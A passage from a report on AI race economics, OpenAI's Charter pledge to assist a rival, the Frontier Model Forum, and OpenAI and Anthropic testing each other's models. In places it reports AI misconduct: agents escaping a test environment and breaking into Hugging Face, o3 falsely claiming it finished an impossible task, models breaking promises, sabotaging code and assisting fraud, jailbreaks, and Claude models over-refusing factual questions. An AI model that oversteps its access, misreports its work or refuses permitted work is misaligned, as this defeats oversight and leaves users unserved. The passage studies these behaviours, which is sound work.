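A common rule that also raised safety's share of computing power to 25% would bring the probability down to 4.1%.

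A laboratory can still do substantial research with 0.06% of its computing power, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months however the laboratories use it. After 69 months, 0.06% of the total is more than three times what a racing laboratory used for research at the start. Under the common rule, the laboratories in effect work on safety while they wait for better computers. If a slowdown also discouraged them from buying chips, the takeoff would last even longer.

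The contest between laboratories seems to be the main cause of the danger, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If laboratories already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The average of the two figures is 65%. Neither figure is right on its own, because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the hazard reinforce each other.

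Gan also runs a milder scenario, in which racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe and a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is removed before the hazard externality, 20% if it is removed after, and 44% on average. An agreement to share profits would weaken the contest, but laboratories could still ignore some of the danger they create for others, and on average this hazard externality is the larger problem here.

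### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates. The research share of 50%, the growth of computing power and the size of the prize are also assumptions, as is the idea that the danger ends once the takeoff is complete.

Nobody has measured the strength of the contest. Gan sets it at whatever level makes three racing laboratories choose a 50% research share. The contest therefore accounts for any of the assumed speed that discounting and the hazard externality do not. If latecomers can catch up easily, as Askell and colleagues noted they have in other markets, a head start may be worth less than the model requires, and something else would have to explain the speed.

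This method fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if its probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, because no level of contest sensitivity then makes laboratories settle on 50% of their computing power for research. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and the original contest sensitivity, they use 95% for research, the most the model allows. With a low probability of catastrophe, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push them past 50% without any contest.

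The 11.8% limit is a problem, because AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10% in surveys. Gan replies that the surveys were about the future in general, and that development at full speed should be more dangerous. That is reasonable, but it means the results apply only to people who already think unrestrained development is quite dangerous.

The advantage of a common rule depends less on the assumptions than the exact figures do. For instance, if the takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. But this rule is the one that is best for the laboratories' owners. The model leaves out customers' gains from better AI and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, so it provides no evidence about how widely the benefits would spread.

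### One laboratory's restraint

If one of the three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06% and the others are free to respond, they reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The two rivals still compete with each other for the prize, and a catastrophe at either would also destroy the laboratory that cut its share.

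Rivals may even speed up when one laboratory holds back. Their chances of winning improve, which can make them more or less eager to gain another month, depending on the size of the prize. In a level race, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small act of restraint does not change rivals' speed.

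Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. This is partly because laboratories in the model choose their research share only once, so none can punish a rival by speeding up later. The threat of such punishment sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Real developers can change course, so Gan's model is probably too pessimistic about pledges that rivals can monitor, though it is a better guide to pledges that nobody can check.

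### Better safety research may not slow the race

If developers share methods for controlling AI, everyone's safety research should become more productive. Gan finds that this helps, but laboratories use part of the improvement to go faster. When safety research is 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% if laboratories don't speed up. But racing laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tests, the extra speed cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

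Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every laboratory must put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing laboratories put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, a large improvement but still far above the 4.1% that the same safety share achieves under a common rule. For the same reason, Gan expects the audits in a White House accord of September 2026 to lower risk without slowing the race.

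Fudenberg and Koh find, more hopefully, that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the threshold rises faster and firms sacrifice less growth by staying on it. In Gan's model, faster safety progress leaves less danger to avoid, so a month of delay is worth less. Both mechanisms are plausible, and which one is stronger may depend on whether developers know of a threshold they can follow or only see the risk decline gradually.

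Neither model shows whether collaboration would lead developers to spend more on safety. In one, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and in the other, the laboratories cannot choose what share goes to safety.

### Fewer developers

Gan's results support the 2013 model's conclusion that fewer competitors are safer. With two laboratories instead of three, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, the takeoff lasts less than 15 months and the probability is 81%. But each laboratory's computing power in the model doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are, so going from three to two is like one of them closing down. In a merger, the new company would keep both laboratories' computers.

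*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modelling a merger, because it divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. In the model, when more firms share the pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed and a smaller part into safety. As a result, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

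When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it lowers the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the same threshold and raises it when the number is above. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry that has already consolidated.

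Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more optimistic than Gan about what one firm can do. If a firm can credibly commit to caution, they expect its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They think a government project that puts safety before speed could play a similar role.

Competition can also lead firms to release systems too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this can happen even when the firms would choose the best date for society if they maximised their joint profits. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, so sharing technical work might increase the risk. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which firms wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments.

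### Why the results on openness differ

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Much of the apparent disagreement about openness arises because models describe different kinds of openness and make different assumptions about whether rivals have time to react.

Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal their capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues warned in 2013 that this can make a race more dangerous. Their conclusions differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, whereas a firm in the 2026 model can speed up when it sees its rival do so, which removes the reward for cheating. This suggests that openness about capabilities should help most while developers can still respond to one another. Near the end of a race, when they may not have time to respond,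 it may instead increase the danger.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop only permanently and don't know whether their rival is a reckless type that never will. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But when trust is moderate and news travels faster, each firm may be tempted to wait until the other has stopped, so the two no longer stop together. Stopping together becomes possible again only when news travels even faster.

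Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All would work from the same frontier and arrive at the same time, so there would be no lead to win. Each laboratory's research would also bring the benefits forward for everyone in the same proportion as it raised the shared danger, so none would have a reason to go faster than the common rule.

Gan's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's worry that publishing code and algorithms would tighten the race, but it requires publication to be complete and immediate. Bostrom has in mind developers who know much the same things but still compete to finish first, and Gan acknowledges that actual publication is closer to that situation. Releases come late, laboratories keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is public. Each of these gives developers a reason to race again.

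Bostrom was also unsure whether openness would speed up AI. A rule that forced companies to publish would make new ideas less profitable and could reduce investment in research. But researchers would repeat less of each other's work, and companies would still have reasons to invest, because they need skilled staff to make use of other people's discoveries and the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. A single developer that chose on its own to become more open would plausibly speed up progress.

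Bostrom sees other benefits in openness. Free software spreads the gains, though mainly to people with the skills and equipment to use it. Openness may also make it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. He favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans, which does not require publishing its code.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own model. Its example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. A public warning lets others protect themselves, but it also suggests to rivals that the laboratory has made progress. A rival then has a reason to slow down, because the technology looks more dangerous, and a reason to speed up, because success looks closer. It may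 speed up if the warning is a strong sign of progress and it still seems possible to catch up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often.

Ding finds that adding a confidential channel to public warnings can make each public warning less likely to provoke a rival. Voluntary public warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of accident, because it will then report only when the protection outweighs the effect on its rival. Subsidies can lead it to report even when the protection is smaller than that effect. These results are theoretical, and Ding says that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The results also concern evidence of danger, so they do not undermine Bostrom's support for sharing safety techniques. A method for controlling AI need not reveal how far its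 inventor has progressed.

### When cooperation speeds up development

Developers may also pool computing power, data and discoveries without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) argues that such pooling would increase the expected damage unless somebody charged the developers for it.

Kapelko builds on *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model in which firms compete to deploy AGI first. In the model, a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally, so the prospect of one, however severe, doesn't affect a firm's choice between leading and following and doesn't deter it from racing. Over a range of project values called the "suicide region", firms race even though the expected result is a loss.

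When two firms pool resources, both projects become more valuable and are deployed sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. The chance of a safe deployment is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *e* is about 2.718, *τ* is the time spent on safety research and *λ* is now that research's rate of progress. If *λ* is 0.5 a year, for example, three years of research leave a 22% chance of an unsafe deployment. If cooperation cuts the time to two years, the chance rises to 37%.

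Kapelko's remedy is an independent matchmaker that finds partners for the firms and draws up the agreements. It charges a Pigouvian fee, equal to the expected harm of a deal to other people, and spends the money on safety research. Firms would join voluntarily, because finding partners and checking on them on their own would cost more than the fee. Firms that made deals without the matchmaker would lose access to future deals. With enough deals, safety research would advance fast enough to close the suicide region.

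If too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable, no number of deals is enough for the plan to work. In a stricter version of the model, any overlap makes a very large number of deals counterproductive, because capability grows in proportion to spending while safety builds up more slowly. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure how much each project contributes to capability before funding it. Kapelko accepts that this is hard, and that there is still no agreed way to separate safety contributions from capability contributions in research into how AI models work internally.

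## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

In its Charter, a short public statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

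### How the pledge could reduce haste

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. If OpenAI kept its pledge, the leading developer would have one fewer competitor at the stage when rushing is most dangerous.

The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of what the pledge could achieve. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if one of three teams drops out. It falls from 50% to zero if one of two drops out, because the remaining team has no competitor. The pledge would therefore do the most good if OpenAI were the leader's only serious competitor.

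The model doesn't cover OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. OpenAI's researchers and computers would extend that rival's lead, but AGI would arrive sooner if the rival used them to improve capabilities.

The pledge could also change behaviour before anyone triggered it. A leader that trusted OpenAI to step aside would have less reason to skimp on safety late in development, and a developer that wanted OpenAI's help would have to be careful enough to qualify for it. But being the first to trigger the pledge would become more valuable, which would give developers a reason to hurry.

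OpenAI's leaders at first described the commitment in strong terms. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received little or nothing (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the pledge as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

But the Charter also commits OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI (2025) quoted that line to California's attorney general when defending its plan to restructure. This commitment is compatible with the pledge to stop competing, since a company can race until another developer is close to building AGI and then stop. Until then, however, OpenAI adds to the race.

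### Who decides, and what counts as assisting

OpenAI named no outside judge, so by default it decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it could almost always find a reason to say no. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. An OpenAI director who wanted to keep competing could cite either remark, even though a project can be safety-conscious without having solved alignment.

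Closeness is just as hard to judge. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves room for argument about which work counts and how to measure it. OpenAI would also have to forecast the progress of a competitor whose best models may be secret. The wording doesn't specify whether OpenAI would have to stop if both were close, for example if the rival had a 60% chance of success within two years and OpenAI had a 55% chance, or which project OpenAI should help if two qualified.

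Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) examines how OpenAI could assist a leading rival. OpenAI could merge with the rival, form a joint venture or carry out joint research. It could also act alone by slowing its own development, moving its researchers to safety work or putting them on leave. Acting alone would fulfill the promise to stop competing but would give the rival little help.

### The problem with competition law

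European Union law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The prohibition does not cover a pledge that OpenAI makes and carries out alone, but it could cover the "case-by-case agreements" in OpenAI's Charter.

Hua and Belfield find that the legal risk is highest when two companies could each have built the technology, they start cooperating shortly before launch, and no other competitor is viable. The pledge was written for a situation close to this one. The companies could ask for an exemption, but they would have to show that cooperation led directly to a safer product and that a milder measure, such as stricter audits, would not have worked as well. Competition authorities usually assume that rivalry makes products better, so the companies would need evidence that this race was making AI less safe.

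The exemption also requires that some effective competition remain. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22, because leaving more competitors makes the agreement more likely to be lawful but less effective at ending the race.

They advise each company to decide alone, to cooperate early if it must cooperate, and to move staff into safety research instead of closing its AI work altogether. A company acting alone should not discuss the timing or method of its withdrawal with the leader. This protects the company legally but weakens the pledge, because a leader deciding whether to slow down can hardly rely on a withdrawal that nobody may discuss with it.

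If several developers publicly promised to step aside for one another, regulators might treat the promises as an understanding between them. In a 2016 case, the European Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken antitrust rules by announcing future price rises, although they had no direct agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that a US antitrust suit from September 2026 relies on AI companies' public statements about slowing down.

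### What OpenAI would give up

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions for cooperation. Only one, shared downside, clearly favours the pledge, because a disaster caused by the leading developer would hurt OpenAI too.

The other conditions are less favourable. OpenAI's exposure would be extremely high, since Hua and Belfield note that a company keeping such a pledge might effectively have to shut down or change its business fundamentally. The advantage from breaking the promise is also greatest late in the race, when the prize is near. OpenAI would share in the leader's success only if it negotiated a share, and its bargaining position would be weak because it would already have promised to stop competing. As for trust, Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, but Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes an intense rivalry between the two companies and suggests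 that it hastened the AI boom. Others would probably also have no later chance to punish OpenAI for breaking its word.

OpenAI tried to deal with investors' incentives in advance. From 2019, investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire financial stake. Board members who held a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

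These safeguards were severely tested in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described the pressure on the board in a letter to California's attorney general. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and everyone else at the company, and employees threatened to resign en masse while they were waiting for a planned sale of their shares. The dispute was not about the pledge, and many employees supported Altman for reasons other than the share sale. But a board that had to reverse the dismissal of one executive would probably have struggled to hand the company's work to a competitor.

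OpenAI's leaders sometimes put off what investors want. They ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026). But investors keep their shares when a listing is delayed, and those shares could be worth far less if OpenAI stopped competing and assisted a rival.

### The pledge after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The proposal did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions, including the Charter, before they let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)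 by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose members include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee.

The legal protection is weaker than this suggests. The campaign points out that OpenAI did not put the pledge in the new company's certificate of incorporation, which it would have had to do to make the pledge legally binding. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use to carry out its mission. The state could presumably go to court if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would have a harder time proving that OpenAI had to stop competing on a particular date, because the wording leaves so much open. The agreement requires OpenAI to notify the state before changing its mission, but not before changing the Charter. A rival hoping for OpenAI's help is not a party to the agreement.

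Another concession, which may be more useful, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. If stepping aside counts as a safety matter, the directors could not refuse to do it just because investors would lose money. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety matter, and almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

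In April 2026, Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, that left out the promise to step aside. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, which goes further than the text. Altman neither repeated the promise nor withdrew it.

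The next day, another arrangement tied to AGI seemed to end (Willison, 2026). Under its terms, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Without this arrangement, Microsoft might be able to keep using the technology even if OpenAI stopped competing.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the pledge intact, but little public sign of how the company regarded it. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on its mission and describe any preparations for carrying it out. In a policy statement the same month, OpenAI promised to work with other leading developers on common standards and to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. This promise differs from the Charter pledge because all developers would slow down together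 and none would have to stop competing.

Other developers do not seem to have made a pledge like OpenAI's. In 2021, Hua and Belfield discussed matching pledges only as a possibility, and if any frontier developer has made one since, it has attracted little notice.

### Whether OpenAI should already have stopped

Some critics think the condition for OpenAI's pledge has already been met. A post summarised in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* concludes that OpenAI should stop competing, because Altman's forecasts had fallen to about two years and OpenAI's main models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

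The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman has since said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, close competitors may well have a better-than-even chance of building one within two years.

A leaderboard, however, compares released models on a given day. It is weak evidence of who will build AGI first, and the order can change within weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its leaders presented as a step towards AGI, and then used a stronger unreleased model to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Given those results, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI was clearly behind. The critics would also have to show that Anthropic or Google is sufficiently careful, which a leaderboard of capabilities doesn't measure.

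The pledge is weak when the leading developers are close together, because each can believe that it is ahead, and then none is required to step aside. The 2013 model also predicts that developers take the least precaution in close races.

### Has the pledge made any difference?

The best argument that the pledge has been useful starts with OpenAI's restructuring. Because the pledge was published, the attorneys general could insist on it, and OpenAI had to keep it public. Not For Private Gain argues that this preserves the difference between building AGI and ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The pledge also warned early investors and employees that the company might one day stop competing. And since it was always meant for the last stage of development, eight years without using it do not prove that it is useless.

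The pledge has arguably made no difference. OpenAI has announced no agreement with another project under it and has not explained how it would choose a project to assist. No competitor is known to have taken more care because it expected OpenAI to step aside.

OpenAI has slowed down for reasons other than a rival being ahead. The chair of its nonprofit's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. In August 2026 the company paused some of its development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

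The second case is more convincing about haste. The pledge influenced what regulators demanded of OpenAI, but there is no evidence that it has delayed a model or increased anyone's safety work.

Keeping the pledge could also concentrate power. OpenAI promised in the same Charter not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power", but if it stepped aside, the leading developer would have one fewer competitor, and if every rival did the same, it would have none. Altman seems to have moved away from that outcome. In a blog post that Euronews quoted in April 2026, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring".

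## The Frontier Model Forum and joint safety testing

OpenAI wrote its pledge for the last stage of AI development, but rival developers can work on safety together at any time, and several have done so since 2023. Bostrom expected collaboration to increase safety work by easing the pressure of the race. Collaboration might increase safety work even while the race continues, because some safety research helps every developer, whoever pays for it. For example, a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon works on every company's models.

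### Why each laboratory pays too little

Suppose there are four laboratories, and each dollar spent on such research is worth 40 cents to every laboratory, including the one that spends it. A laboratory that spends a dollar gets 40 cents back and loses 60, so none pays alone. But the dollar is worth $1.60 to the four together. If each laboratory spends a dollar, each gets back $1.60 and gains 60 cents.

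An agreement to pay is still fragile. If one laboratory keeps its dollar while the other three pay, it receives $1.20 without contributing, twice what it would gain by paying. The three that pay still gain 20 cents each, so they might tolerate one free rider. If a second laboratory stops paying, the remaining two each lose 20 cents.

Some safety research pays for itself, as Brundage suggested, and needs no joint fund. Other research mainly benefits the public. If a dollar returned 20 cents to each laboratory and $5 to everyone else, the four laboratories would get back only 80 cents in total, so they would lose money on the research even if they cooperated perfectly. A joint fund is most useful for research that returns less than its cost to any one laboratory but more than its cost to the four combined, provided that the laboratories don't cut their own research in response.

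### The Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony to the US Congress by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, lists the same six members. They did not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

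In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the partners, so the companies supplied only part of the money. Amazon and Meta do not appear among the backers. Like the free rider in the example, they can use the published results without having paid for them, though they may support the Forum's work in other ways.

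The fund made its first grants in April 2024. It has helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, by the research group SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explains that developers and regulators need to know whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

A second round, which the Forum announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, or at least $450,000 each on average. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists their projects, which fall roughly into four groups:

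- Biological risks. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats that mimic proteins, Faculty AI on automated tests for dangerous biological help, and FutureHouse on benchmarks for AI that designs experiments.
- Cyberattacks. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform with and without AI tools, Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark and studying how much AI helps people, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing AI agents that operate computers.
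- Oversight of AI systems. Apollo Research is building monitors for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto are studying how to keep groups of AI agents in check.
- Other safety tests. FAR.AI is measuring the gap between models' safeguards and the people who attack them, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

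Judging by the titles, only the three oversight projects deal at all directly with the control problem. Most of the others are about how much a model could help a criminal or terrorist. That is useful safety work, but it does not show how to make a highly capable system do what its makers intend.

The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund since then, so an organisation that the developers support now oversees the grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gave the fund's size as "$10 million+" in April 2024, and the Forum still uses that figure, which suggests that no large contribution has followed.

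### How the fund compares with its backers' budgets

OpenAI alone reportedly took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it takes in $10 million, roughly the size of the whole fund, in a little over two hours.

The fund also seems small compared with the research it could have supported. The Forum chose its 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals. Funding 100 proposals at the average grant size would have cost about $45 million. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but it is hard to believe that only 11 were worth funding.

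None of this shows how much the members spend on safety in total. AI companies do not publish their safety budgets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company spent more after joining the Forum, or whether its contribution replaced research it would have paid for anyway. Even published budgets would be hard to compare. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public but also makes the model easier to sell, so one company might count the cost as safety work and another as product development.

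The grants probably paid for some research that no single company would have funded. The case that the Forum has increased safety work depends on these few million dollars and its members' staff time. The money, at least, is a small sum for companies of this size.

### What members share with one another

Exchanging information costs much less than funding research, and the Forum has made more progress with it. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

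- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and corrupted training data
- threats, such as the likely identity and methods of people who try to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information has helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the information to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It intends to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum.

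This is the best evidence that the Forum spreads knowledge its members lacked. A company can try a rival's list of jailbreaks on its own model the same day. But the evidence comes from the Forum itself, and the update includes neither the number of reports nor an example of a safeguard that a company changed because of one. Most of the information also seems to be about misuse and security. A brief from January 2026 comes closer to the control problem, since it is about whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

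That brief was one of six the Forum published in the first seven months of 2026. Another covers adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers without permission. As Meserole told Congress, this can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation also helps competitors catch up, so the members have both safety and commercial reasons to cooperate against it.

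Later in the year the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how the scale combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, two companies may judge the same jailbreak differently, or spend their time on minor weaknesses while serious ones go unfixed. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

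For now, this scale only helps developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. They could also use it to set a standard, for instance by agreeing not to release a model with an unfixed jailbreak above a certain rating.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests.

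OpenAI (2025) examined four areas and compared the Claude models with its own:

| Area | What the tests examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Whether a model keeps to its original instructions when a user tries to override them | In the easier of two secrecy tests, o3 and both Claude models never revealed a password. The Claude models were the best at resisting users who contradicted the original instructions. |
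| Jailbreaks | Whether disguised or manipulative requests get round a model's safeguards | The Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini, although grading errors explained part of the gap. |
| Invented facts | Whether a model makes things up when it cannot search the web | The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. |
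| Scheming | Whether a model cheats, breaks promises or lies about what it has done, in 13 staged tasks with 100 runs of each | OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least. Overall there was almost no difference between the two companies. |

The results on invented facts show what a rival's tests can reveal. The Claude models made few false statements, mainly because they often declined to answer. When they answered short factual questions, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. OpenAI recommended giving this more attention in future Claude models.

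In one of the scheming tasks, a model could gain access to a restricted tool by promising not to use it, but later breaking the promise would bring a much better result. In another, models were told to write software that was impossible to write. In one run, o3 recognized this and then reported that it had finished. Letting a model reason before it acted did not reliably help, and Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without.

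Anthropic's tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's o3 did best. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. No model from either company appeared to be seriously misaligned.

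The results are not a valid basis for ranking the two companies, because OpenAI had designed almost all its scheming tasks to catch this behaviour in its own smaller models, and each company knew its own systems better than its rival's. Some models also identified the scenarios as tests, which may have changed how they behaved.

### What the exchange added

The exchange mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. Anthropic's results supported OpenAI's finding that its reasoning models were more robust than its other models, and OpenAI was already working on most of the weaknesses they revealed. The newest part of Anthropic's testing was a set of unusual scenarios, including tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI also concluded that standard testing software would make such exchanges easier.

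OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model before the companies published their results, and it credited the improvements partly to its own new training method. OpenAI's tests suggested that Anthropic's models were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models and too reluctant to answer factual questions. Neither company has shown that it changed a model because of the other's tests.

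The exchange still produced tests that probably would not have happened otherwise, at least not with those safeguards relaxed. It also let outsiders compare each company's account of its models with that of a competitor, which lacks the developer's obvious reason to go easy on its own product.

Anthropic expected joint tests like its exchange with OpenAI to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Techzine reported that Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a separate dispute over terms of use. The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange since, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to agreeing on one.

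A developer can test a rival's public model without the rival's agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Cooperation would add most before a release, when only the developer has access to the model, but the 2025 exchange covered only models that were already public.

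### The three-company plan of September 2026

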